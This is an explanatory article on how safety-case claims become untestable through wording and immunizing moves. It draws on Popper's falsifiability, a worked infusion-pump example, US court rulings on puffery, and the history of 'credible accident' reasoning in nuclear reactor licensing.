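# Unfalsifiable safety claims and immunizing moves in assurance arguments

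## Safety cases, their claims, and what makes a claim testable

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for systems such as railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, and regulators read them when deciding whether to let a system run. Claims are the statements in the case that its writers assert to be true. A claim is unfalsifiable when no observation could count against it. Some claims are unfalsifiable as first worded. Others become unfalsifiable later, when a defender responds to an awkward test result or an accident by changing the claim's terms, its assumptions or how much the evidence counts. An immunizing move is a change of this kind that removes a refutation without adding anything testable.

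Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a London consultancy, laid most of their conceptual foundations in the 1990s, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recount in *Safety Cases*. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can go into service. Redmill (2014), in *Safety Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalled that people in the 1980s defined a safety case by three questions it had to answer: what could go wrong, why it won't, and what if it did.

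### The parts of a safety case

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends, for example, that manufacturers submit a safety case with each new infusion pump, a device that pushes a drug through a tube into a patient at a set rate. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) lists three main elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The argument links the two and explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

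Suppose a manufacturer's top-level claim is that its pump is acceptably safe for giving drugs to adults on hospital wards. No single test can check that, so the argument breaks it into smaller claims, here one for each hazard. One hazard on FDA's list is free flow, in which the drug runs into the patient uncontrolled. It can happen when a valve breaks or when the pump is much higher than the infusion site, where the drug enters the body. A lower-level claim, with invented figures, might read: "With the pump up to one metre above the infusion site, the patient never receives more than 10 per cent over the programmed volume in any hour." For evidence, engineers hang the pump a metre up, disable the main valve and weigh what comes out of the tube.

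Two more parts, context and assumptions, define what the claim covers. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines a common way of drawing these arguments as diagrams, and it includes the rule that "claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context." For the pump, the context would name adult patients, hospital wards and the tubing sets on the label. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, for example that ward staff replace worn tubing on schedule. Both apply to the whole argument beneath them.

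Context and assumptions also determine what could count against a claim. If the pump gives a child a double dose at home, that does not count against the claim about adults on wards, because the context excludes children and home use. The bench test needs its own assumptions, such as that the scales are accurate. These are auxiliary assumptions, the extra statements needed to predict an observation from a claim.

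The notation requires each claim to be a single proposition with a subject and a verb. Readers can then agree or disagree with the claim, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone could find out whether it is true. SCSC also warns that using the notation does nothing to establish that an argument is true.

### What Popper meant by falsifiable

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to distinguish empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. He proposed that a statement is empirical if experience could refute it. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book on scientific method, he counts "It will rain here tomorrow" as empirical but not "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", because no weather could contradict the second statement.

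The exact definition comes later in the book. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, starts from what he calls basic statements, which are reports of particular observable facts at particular places and times. "This pump delivered 30 millilitres on Ward 3 between 14:00 and 14:10" would be one. Now take every such statement that anyone could consistently make, true or not. A theory is falsifiable if it splits them into two groups, neither of them empty: the statements it contradicts and the statements it permits. The contradicted ones are its "potential falsifiers", or possible refuters in plainer words. (The second group has to have members as well, which keeps out self-contradictions. Those rule out everything.)

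A falsifiable statement rules something out. The free-flow claim rules out any hour in which a pump hanging within a metre of the infusion site delivers 11 per cent too much. If the manufacturer tightened the limit from 10 per cent to 5, the claim would rule out more and give the hospital more information. Popper thought that, in general, the more easily a statement could clash with observation, the more information about the world it carries.

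People who use the word "falsifiable" casually tend to confuse it with several other ideas, including falsehood. A falsifiable claim can be true. The free-flow claim has countless possible refuters, but if it is true, none of them ever happens. Popper distinguished falsifiability, which is a matter of logical form, from falsification, which requires people to accept an observation that contradicts the theory.

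An observation can also be logically possible but impossible to make in practice. If pumps kept no log and nobody on the ward measured what was left in the bag, a 20 per cent overdose would contradict the claim without anyone knowing. FDA encountered something similar. In some reports of harm or malfunction, the manufacturer couldn't identify the problem and entered it as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these cases to design faults, but until then nobody could recognise them as evidence against the designs. A determined defender can also escape any refutation without breaking the rules of logic, for instance by adding an assumption or redefining a term, and Popper conceded that only rules of method could prevent this.

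Popper held that a few stray reports don't refute a theory, and that only an effect other people could reproduce does. A safety engineer can't wait for a failure to be reproduced, because one patient's death matters even if the pump that caused it never malfunctions again. But Popper allowed for less repeatable evidence in a footnote. He wrote that a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", and that if the birds had died before anyone went to look, a doubter could still question witnesses and examine documents, which is roughly what accident investigators do.

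A reviewer can call a claim unfalsifiable and still consider it meaningful. Critics kept attributing to Popper the view that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless, but he called this a myth and said that his falsifiability criterion separates two kinds of meaningful statements. For example, "Somewhere, some day, a pump of this type will save a life" is easy to understand and quite likely true, but no observation could contradict it.

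An untested claim looks much like an untestable one on paper, because neither has been refuted. If the manufacturer never hung the pump above the patient, the free-flow claim is untested, and an afternoon in the laboratory would fix that. But if the claim is that the pump "supports patient safety", and no one has decided what would count as failing to do so, the author has to rewrite the claim before any test can help.

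### One counterexample, or an endless search

Popper's criterion depends on an asymmetry between proof and disproof. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse is true of statements that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, while failing to see one in a particular place shows nothing about other places. Negating one kind of statement gives the other, since "not all swans are white" means the same as "there is a swan that isn't white". Neither kind is limited in space or time, and nobody can search the whole world, so observation can only disprove the universal statement and only prove the existential one.

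"The system is safe" is normally a universal statement. For the pump, it means that the pump never causes any of the listed harms within the stated use and environment. Popper gave natural laws the same form, restating the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A single harmful occasion refutes the safety claim, but no number of hours without harm can prove it. The computer scientist John Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that complete assurance would have to cover every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Because these possibilities may be infinite and the budget is limited, an absolute guarantee is impossible.

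The word "acceptably" makes a safety claim harder to test. A single overdose would disprove a manufacturer's claim that over-delivery never happens. It would not disprove a claim that over-delivery is rare, and no set of observations could do so unless the manufacturer stated a rate.

A claim about the 5,000 pumps a company will ever build could in principle be checked pump by pump, because their number is finite. Popper called claims about a finite class, such as the height of all people now alive, "numerically universal", and separated them from strictly universal statements, which are true of any place and time. He treated the finite kind as a long list of singular statements that one could verify item by item. But the list of pumps is complete only when the last one is scrapped, and the regulator has to decide before the first one ships. At that point the claim might as well be strictly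 universal, because one bad hour could refute it and nothing observed so far can prove it.

Safety cases also contain existential claims, such as "the design includes a safeguard against free flow". A pump is finite, so an engineer could inspect every part of it, but she still couldn't refute the claim if nobody had specified what counts as a safeguard. The claim becomes testable once the author specifies which valve is meant and when it should close. Popper's example of making a claim testable in this way is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare statement that such an element existed gave chemists very little to check, and every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory.

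### Why assurance needs claims that could fail

Popper offered falsifiability as a convention for separating science from everything else, and he accepted that people with other aims for science would reject it, as many philosophers have. The argument for testable safety claims doesn't need that boundary, because it rests on a narrower point. If a claim in a safety case is wrong and some observation would contradict it, a tester, a reviewer or a nurse with a measuring jug has a chance of finding the error, perhaps before anyone is hurt. If no observation would contradict the claim, neither tests nor accidents can reveal that it is wrong.

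Pure tautologies are slightly different because they contain no error to discover. An example is "The pump will deliver the right dose or it won't." Such sentences are usually harder to recognize than this one, and they do harm when a reader mistakes them for information about the pump.

When FDA staff review a safety case, they use data from pumps already on the market to check whether its arguments hold up, and FDA suggests that manufacturers do the same. This check only works for claims that the data could contradict.

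Testability is only a minimal requirement, since a company could fill a safety case with claims that are easy to check but irrelevant. It is also unclear whether safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and they say the same is true of most safety activities. One objection to safety cases that they consider credible is confirmation bias, which means that people who set out to show something is true tend to look mainly for evidence that supports it.

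### The 2014 exchange on the System Safety list

Safety engineers argued about this in February 2014 on the System Safety mailing list. In *Safety Cases*, Martyn Thomas (2014) opened the thread by recalling a US National Academies report to which he had contributed. Under that report, every claim on which a system's dependability rests should be stated unambiguously and supported by scientifically valid evidence that it is true. He then asked four questions. What properties does the system need? What evidence would be adequate to show it has them? Is that evidence practical to get and, if not, what is the strongest related property for which adequate evidence would be practical to get? And what should be done about the gap?

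Andrew Rae (2014), replying in *Safety Cases* from the University of York, asked: if the system did not have the properties it needs, "what activities or tests would be adequate to reveal ..." He thought that focusing on showing that something is true works against a proper search for contradictory evidence. Most evidence can't fully establish a safety property, so the best an engineer can do is choose evidence that had a good chance of revealing that the property was missing.

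For example, an engineer who wants to show that the pump delivers correctly can log a thousand hours of correct delivery. But if the pump was level with the patient the whole time, a pump prone to free flow when raised might have produced the same log. Rae's question would lead her to test the pump a metre higher. She can use that question only if the claim is falsifiable, because nobody can design a test to reveal a missing property without knowing what its absence would look like.

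Rae asked the list how often anyone had seen an analysis of a finished or nearly finished design show that the design wasn't safe enough and lead to a correction. In his experience with quantitative risk analysis, this had happened only when someone reviewed the analysis, never while the analysts were carrying it out. This is one man's recollection, but it is what we would expect from confirmation bias.

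Peter Bishop, chief scientist at Adelard, wrote in *Safety Cases* (2014) that certainty is hard and perhaps impossible to get, but that trying to falsify a claim and failing "can help to increase your confidence in the case". He said Britain's nuclear regulators already take this approach by requiring "independent confidence building measures", separate from the supplier's own work, which could in principle disprove the claim that the system is acceptable.

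Unlike Popper, Bishop wants failed attempts to refute a claim to raise confidence in it, which is closer to how Bayesians treat evidence. Popper held that a theory that survives severe tests has only "proved its mettle", and he denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable. A regulator seems to need something like Bishop's step, since granting a licence to operate requires a judgement about how the system will behave in the future.

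In *Safety Cases* (2014), Paul Stachour, a quality engineer at a maker of fire and gas detection equipment, described how his colleagues test their products. Once they believe they have built a safe product, they try to show that it is unsafe. They cut a wire, corrupt the checksum on a message or plant a bogus value in a hidden variable, then check whether the product detects the fault, reports it and recovers. Stachour also asked whether the team had listed every possible fault. He answered "Probably not", though he thought they had the important ones.

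## Wording that leaves a claim with no possible refuter

Stachour's colleagues can test a gas detector by cutting one of its wires because everyone agrees that the detector has failed if it doesn't report the fault. Many claims in safety cases have no such clear criterion for failure, often because of one or two words. A writer can add "may", "adequate" or "where practicable" to a sound claim without noticing that this changes which observations would contradict it.

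### Vague, hedged and empty claims

A claim is vague when readers can't tell exactly which observations would contradict it. "Over-delivery is minimal" is an example. Everyone would agree that a pump that emptied a full bag into a patient in one minute would refute it and that an excess of 0.1 per cent would not, but they could disagree about 15 per cent.

A hedged claim still makes clear which observations would contradict it, but the writer has weakened it so that fewer would. The free-flow claim ruled out any hour with more than 10 per cent over-delivery, whereas a hedged version would allow one such hour in every hundred. A single such hour would refute the original claim, but it would take two in the same hundred to refute the hedged version.

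No observation can contradict an empty claim. For example, "The pump may over-deliver" would be true if every pump over-delivered daily, and nobody could show it to be false if none ever did.

A vague claim can become impossible to refute, depending on how it is applied. If a manufacturer decides what "minimal" means only after seeing each test result, it can count every result as minimal. So a reviewer needs to know who sets the threshold and whether they set it before or after the results come in.

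Testing such claims can do harm. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" to describe a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. A month of testing whether a pump "supports patient safety" would be an example, because the long report would reassure people whatever the results.

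### What the words do

The table applies the common kinds of wording to the infusion pump. All the claims, observations and replies in it are invented.

| Wording | Claim | Critic's observation | Reply the wording permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could" | Worn tubing could cause over-delivery. | Worn tubing causes it in every test. | We said that it could. |
| "should not" | The pump should not exceed the programmed dose. | A pump delivers double the dose. | It shouldn't have. That pump was faulty. |
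| Degree word | Over-delivery is minimal. | A patient receives 15 per cent too much. | For this drug, 15 per cent is minimal. |
| "as far as practicable" | The design reduces free flow as far as practicable. | A rival's pump has a second valve. | A second valve wasn't practicable in ours. |
| "under normal conditions" | Under normal conditions there is no free flow. | Free flow occurs while a porter moves a patient. | Moving a patient isn't a normal condition. |
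| No time limit | The pump sounds an alarm if the line blocks. | The line stays blocked for ten minutes in silence. | The alarm was still going to sound. |
| No population | Users find the pump easy to program. | Night nurses enter the wrong rate. | We meant users who have had the training. |
| Belief report | We believe the risk of free flow is low. | Three wards report free flow in a month. | We did believe it. |

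"Should not" can protect a safety claim from refutation because it has two meanings. A reader takes "the pump should not deliver an overdose" as a prediction. After an overdose, the defender treats it as a rule that the pump broke, which doesn't make the claim false.

The same problems occur in requirements, which state what a system must do. Many claims in a safety case state that a system meets a requirement, so they inherit its wording. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) warns against the phrase "be able to" in its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023). If a system succeeds once in 100 tests, its supplier could argue that it is "able to" do the job.

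Degree words such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "reasonable" leave someone to decide how much is enough. INCOSE gives the example of a requirement that an airport system display tracking information for "relevant aircraft". The developer ends up deciding which aircraft are relevant, though that decision belongs to the customer. The claim that no credible failure leads to free flow likewise leaves someone to decide which failures are credible.

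INCOSE makes an exception for vague words high up in a hierarchy. A word like "safe" may be acceptable in a requirement on the business as a whole, provided that it is unambiguous there and that engineers break it down into lower-level statements they can verify. This is a fair defence of top-level claims such as "the pump is acceptably safe", but only if the claims below them can be verified. If those claims also use words like "adequate" and "minimal", no observation in the case will show whether the top-level claim is true.

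Escape clauses let the defender exclude an awkward case after it has happened. INCOSE points out that a developer could read a requirement containing "where possible" as optional, even if it also says "shall". Some of these phrases have a fixed meaning elsewhere. In British safety law, for example, "so far as is reasonably practicable" obliges an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a critic can compare the two. Without such a test, the defender decides what was practicable.

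Every safety case has to state the context in which its claims apply. "Under normal conditions" looks like such a statement, but it does not settle in advance which cases count, as "up to one metre above the infusion site" does. *Guideline*, a list of requirement pitfalls on a Clemson University website, treats "normally", "usually" and "typically" as danger signs.

Boeing employees made both a precise and a vague claim about MCAS, software that automatically pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, according to investors' allegations recounted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026). In 2015 employees told the US aviation officials who set pilot training that MCAS operated only in certain high-speed turns, at Mach 0.7 to 0.8. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, and in November 2016 the company's chief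 technical pilot found it active in a simulator at Mach 0.2. This refuted the claim about speed, and he texted a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. According to the investors, he still kept asking the officials to delete references to MCAS because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope". A simulator flight couldn't settle that claim unless someone had specified the envelope.

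Without a time limit, a claim that something will happen can be logically impossible to refute by observation. "The alarm sounds if the line blocks" means only that the alarm sounds at some time after each blockage. However long a tester waits in silence, the alarm could still sound later. If the claim adds "within 30 seconds", 30 seconds of silence after a blockage would refute it.

A claim about "the user" needs to specify which people it covers, because people disagree about who counts as a user. INCOSE notes that babies are arguably users of baby food, so a tester who took the word literally could check whether a baby can order and open it. For a medical device, INCOSE asks whether "the user" is the nurse, the doctor or the patient. If a pump's safety case doesn't define the term, its defenders can pick whichever group made the fewest mistakes.

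### "We believe the risk is low"

A belief report describes the people who wrote the safety case rather than the pump. In a case against Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) examined what could make such a statement false. Omnicare had told investors, in effect, that it believed it was obeying the law. The investors alleged that it was breaking anti-kickback laws and sued under a statute that makes companies liable for untrue statements of material fact.

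The court imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier, her statement is false even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says "I believe" first, the statement is true because she does believe it. It would be false only if she didn't, or if it included a false supporting claim, such as that the company uses a patented technology when it doesn't.

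The court said companies could still be liable for some opinions, because people who read a formal statement of opinion expect it to have some basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But the company wouldn't have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had none.

Reports of free flow can't refute the sentence "we believe the risk of free flow is low", but a reviewer can ask who assessed the risk, what data they used and whether any of their colleagues disagreed. The reviewer can then check the answers.

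### A one per cent chance, and an unlikely one

Numbers can make a hedge testable. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the pump's safety valve has a 1 per cent chance of failing each time it has to close. A single failure wouldn't refute this, because some failures are expected. But if the claim is true, 1,000 independent trials should produce about 10 failures, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. The chance of no failures at all is about one in 23,000, so the trials could also show that the manufacturer was too pessimistic.

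Strictly speaking, no number of failures contradicts the claim, because even 1,000 in a row would be possible. Engineers therefore have to agree on a cut-off before the trials begin, such as rejecting the claim if the valve fails more than 20 times. If the true rate is 1 per cent, this rule would wrongly reject the claim in fewer than two of every thousand such experiments. The cut-off is a rule of method in Popper's sense. The test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, mainly that the trials are independent and resemble real use. It becomes impractical for very rare failures because it needs too many trials.

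In the claim "failure is possible but unlikely", the word "possible" is consistent with any result, including no failures. 900 failures in 1,000 trials would refute "unlikely", but safety engineers argue about whether a valve fails 1, 10 or 50 times in 1,000, and a defender can call failure unlikely at any of those rates. More trials would measure the failure rate more precisely without settling whether the claim was true.

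A percentage doesn't by itself make a claim refutable if the event can happen only once. If an engineer says that a particular rocket has a 1 per cent chance of exploding on its only flight, neither an explosion nor a safe flight would show that she was wrong.

### Puffery in American courts

American judges regularly decide whether a company's safety statement was definite enough to sue over. Investors who allege fraud must show, among other things, that a false or misleading statement was material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Courts call general boasts "puffery" and dismiss claims based on them.

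The investors in the Boeing case challenged 341 statements, many of them made after the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, which killed 189 people. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claims over "the 737 MAX is safe", "the 737 MAX is a very safe airplane" and similar sentences because it found the sentences immaterial and not specific enough. Judge Manish Shah thought only an unreasonable investor would find such simple affirmations meaningful.

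The judge allowed the investors to proceed over statements that pilots could handle an MCAS malfunction with existing procedures. A crew that tried the procedures and still couldn't control the aircraft would refute this claim. The investors allege that Boeing's Safety Review Board had concluded by early November 2018 that pilots wouldn't know how to respond if MCAS activated repeatedly. They also say that the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX tried to follow Boeing's procedures in March 2019, before it crashed and killed all 157 people on board. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish them.

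A Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials crashed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. In *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026), investors objected to seven statements in documents that the railway had used to sell bonds. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that four were puffery, including "[s]afety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern" and a statement that safety was "part of who we are".

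The other three contained definite claims, but the investors hadn't alleged facts that would make them false. Norfolk Southern wrote, for example, that it displayed its "I am Coming Home" safety message prominently in its yards and shops, and that its board had set up a Safety Committee. Anyone could check these claims by visiting a yard or reading the board's minutes. But both could be true of a railway with badly maintained trains, which was the investors' complaint.

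The legal category of puffery overlaps with unfalsifiable claims but is not identical to them. The Second Circuit held that a statement may be too general for an investor to rely on even if its speaker knew it was false and others could verify that it was. Its test is whether the statement would influence a reasonable investor. In Omnicare, the Supreme Court came closer to Popper's idea of falsifiability when it contrasted "mere puffery" with a "determinate, verifiable statement".

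Judges also disagree about the same words. Judge Shah dismissed the claim over "[t]he airplane is safe". *Illinois District Court Narrows Claims In Putative Class Action Against Airplane Manufacturer*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes another case against an airplane manufacturer, in which the court held that this sentence was potentially grounds for a suit, partly because of its context. That court found the company's expressions of "confidence" in its airplane too vague.

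These rulings give companies a reason to be vague, since a specific safety statement can lead to a lawsuit and a general one usually can't. Courts can tolerate vague statements because they expect investors to ignore boasts. A regulator can't ignore the top-level claim of a safety case, because it has to accept or reject that claim.

### The case for hedging

Writers still need hedges to express uncertainty. If an engineer is fairly sure that a valve works but has tested only 40 of them, "the valve never fails" would overstate what she knows. The Supreme Court noted that readers take "I believe" to mean that the speaker is less than certain, which is useful information. A rule against all hedging would push engineers to make claims that are easier to refute but that their evidence doesn't support.

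A better rule is to hedge so that someone can check the hedge later. Suppose the engineer gives a probability for each claim, such as "I am 90 per cent sure this repair will hold for a year". She is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the claims she makes at that level turn out to be true. Forecasters measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

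If she says 90 per cent about 100 repairs and 90 of them hold, her score is 0.09, where lower is better. Saying 99 per cent each time would have scored about 0.098, and saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. She does best by stating the probability that matches her record, so the score penalises excessive hedging as well as overconfidence. "The repair will probably hold" cannot be scored unless her company has fixed in advance what range "probably" covers.

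A bad score counts against the engineer's judgement but doesn't refute any single claim. Scoring also requires many claims whose outcomes are eventually known, and repairs and bench tests supply plenty of those. But a manufacturer may make only a few top-level safety claims in a decade, and patients would have been using the pumps for years before it had enough outcomes to score them.

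## The qualifier "credible" in accident analysis

Engineers usually call the most extreme events "not credible", leave them out of the analysis and claim that the system withstands the rest, rather than put a probability on every event that could hurt someone. A pump manufacturer might claim that its pump withstands all credible accidents. From the 1950s, US regulators based much of nuclear reactor licensing on the word "credible", and argued with critics for decades about what it covered.

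### How the claim can survive any accident

One accident could refute "the pump withstands all credible accidents", but only if people know which accidents belong to the credible set.

Suppose a porter drops a pump one metre onto a hard floor, the valve cracks and a whole bag of the drug runs into the patient. If the manufacturer had published a list of credible accidents that included falls of up to a metre, its claim that the pump withstands every credible accident is false. If it had no list, it can answer that a fall onto that corner of the case wasn't a credible accident. If it answers every accident this way, its claim amounts to "the pump withstands every accident that it withstands", which no accident can contradict. Readers may not notice, because the wording of the claim never changes.

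To make the claim testable, the manufacturer has to fix the set of credible accidents before the event, so that an outsider can tell from a description of an accident whether it belongs. It can do this with a list or a frequency cut-off, such as "every kind of accident that happens more than once in a million hours of use".

If falls weren't on the list, the porter's accident doesn't refute the claim about listed accidents. But the safety case also relies on a second claim, often unstated, that the accidents left off the list are too rare or too mild to matter. The porter's accident is evidence against this second claim.

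### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor sent a report on its "maximum credible accident" to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria*, John Parillo (2019), an engineer at the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines this as the accident whose consequences for the public would be at least as bad as those of any other credible accident in the plant's lifetime. If people living nearby would be safe in that accident, they would be safe in all the milder ones. Applicants generally assumed that much of the core melted but that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, leaked no more than its designers intended.

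The definition explains "maximum" but not "credible". In May 1959, the AEC's licensing director reported that applicants' estimates of the accident varied widely, partly because their reactors differed but more because their engineers' judgements did. A month later Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's work on rules for choosing reactor sites, told a congress in Rome that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of credible accidents. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri, 2022) quotes this admission and describes one attempt to judge credibility by counting failures. An accident was credible if a single equipment failure or operator error could cause it. It became less credible with each further independent failure it required, and an accident that needed more than three or four might count as incredible.

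This is an improvement on judgement alone because an outsider can count failures. But the count is a good guide to frequency only if the failures are independent. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a billion demands. If a fire in a shared cable duct disables all three once in 100,000 demands, they fail together about 10,000 times as often.

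The AEC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, didn't want numbers in the regulations. In *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, they wrote that no experiment could yet prove such numbers correct and that printing them would give a false sense of certainty. For their own reviews they used a "generalized accident", in which fixed fractions of the core's radioactive material, including all of the noble gases, escape into the containment. They called this accident an "arbitrary artifact".

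But a regulator can still fix the details of an arbitrarily chosen accident. Once it has specified how much material escapes, an applicant can calculate the dose at the site boundary and a reviewer can check the calculation. In 1962 the AEC's rules specified how much core damage applicants should assume and limited the whole-body dose at the boundary to 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over two hours. The maximum credible accident later became the "design-basis accident". Designers must plan for this accident and include safety equipment that keeps its consequences small.

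Choosing one accident to analyze doesn't show that it was the right choice. In *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), the AEC's collection of responses to its draft rules, an atomic energy project at the University of Michigan Law School doubted that anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely enough. It proposed that applicants list every type of credible accident for their reactor, and that the AEC stop basing its decision on the worst one alone.

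People in the industry also changed what they meant by "hypothetical". In the 1950s, some called the maximum credible accident the "maximum hypothetical accident". By the 1970s, promoters of nuclear power used "hypothetical" for accidents that they didn't expect to happen. The West German physicist Wolf Häfele argued in 1974 that engineers could make the risk smaller than any number they chose, though never zero, and he assigned the remaining risk to the domain of "hypotheticality". *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013), a paper on how nuclear risk assessment kept its credibility after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, quotes a former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels who went further and said he considered an accident impossible once it became inconceivable.

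### From judgement to a number

In 1966, experts reviewing two large American reactors realised that a melting core might break through the containment. Applicants had assumed for years that the containment would hold even if the core melted. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that an AEC task force then backed the industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, considered research into extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

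Engineers reclassified an accident just after learning that the plant might not withstand it, which looks like an immunizing move. But the new position added a testable claim, that the cooling system would work. According to Goumri, preliminary tests later indicated that the system was less reliable than experts had assumed.

If "credible" depends on reliability, somebody has to say how reliable is enough. A frequency cut-off does that, but people who agree on the cut-off can still disagree about which side of it an accident falls. This happened around 1970 over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. All four American reactor manufacturers called the accident not credible. General Electric, one of the four, put the chance of it at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought about one shutdown attempt in 1,000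 would fail. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

General Electric's figure was at least easy to refute. If 1,000 reactors each had one such disturbance a year, the staff's figure would imply one failure to shut down every year on average, while General Electric's would imply one about every 400 billion years. A single failure anywhere would be very hard to reconcile with General Electric's figure, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

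The staff's own targets were harder to check. They wanted the probability of a major accident to be at most one in a million, and that of any single type, such as a failed shutdown, at most one in ten million. Wellock calls these targets unverifiable because confirming the second would take generations of operating experience. The second target also depends on how analysts divide accidents into types. Twenty types that each just met it would together have a probability of two in a million, twice the overall target. An analyst could also split one type that failed the target into ten narrower types that passed, without making any reactor safer.

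### WASH-1400 and its critics

The AEC left its most severe category of accident, "Class 9", out of environmental impact statements because it judged the probability of such accidents to be one in 100 million and therefore considered them not credible. In March 1973, White House environmental advisers passed on the Environmental Protection Agency's demand that if the AEC was telling the world that these accidents were incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so."

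The AEC hoped to answer with the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975. His team drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. The team combined these with fault trees, which trace the failure of a system back to its valves, pumps and power supplies. Engineers can estimate failure rates for those parts from experience and use them to calculate the probability of each accident.

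AEC leaders expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The August 1974 draft estimated the probability at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times as high. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than from the design-basis accident. So planning for the worst credible accident had not covered the lesser ones, although regulators had assumed it would. Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

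Critics attacked the study's numbers. According to Downer, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had run the AEC's earlier accident studies, said predicting probabilities from such meagre data would be "charlatanism". The NRC commissioned a review from a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a shared cause. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded.

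In a January 1979 statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it did not "regard as reliable" the study's estimate of overall risk. That month, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and he replied, "That's exactly right."

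Uncertainty on this scale can make a cut-off useless. Suppose analysts estimate that an accident happens once in ten million years, but could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The true frequency could then be above or below a cut-off of once in a million years, so the analysts can't tell from their estimate whether the accident is credible.

The study also had defenders. Science Applications, Inc., concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, though even it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's predictions with the operating record of American commercial reactors. Such a check is possible because the study gave numbers for common events as well as rare ones. Lewis and colleagues thought the method sound and urged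 the NRC to use it more, especially to find where the risks lay. Nobody could have run a similar check on the bare judgement that Class 9 accidents were incredible, because it had no intermediate steps.

### "Realistic", "plausible" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Other qualifiers work in much the same way. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, warn developers of self-driving vehicles against dismissing a fault as "unrealistic" without data. Their example is a lightning strike on a moving vehicle. Researchers have recorded such strikes, but a developer might say they could not happen in the real world. The paper asks the developer only to include lightning in the risk analysis, which might well find the risk acceptable, and does not require the vehicle to keep driving normally after a strike. The developer would then have to state how often strikes happen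 and how they affect the vehicle, and a critic could show that either claim was wrong.

"Plausible" is weaker still, because it describes how convincing a scenario seems to someone. People can find a detailed story plausible even if the events in it almost never happen, and they can find a common failure implausible because they have never seen one.

"Reasonably foreseeable" at least refers to what people could have known before the accident. If a manufacturer says nobody could have foreseen a cracked valve, an earlier complaint from a hospital or an engineer's memo about brittle valves would be evidence against that claim. The phrase still doesn't specify how frequent an event must be to qualify, and people can disagree about how much foresight is reasonable.

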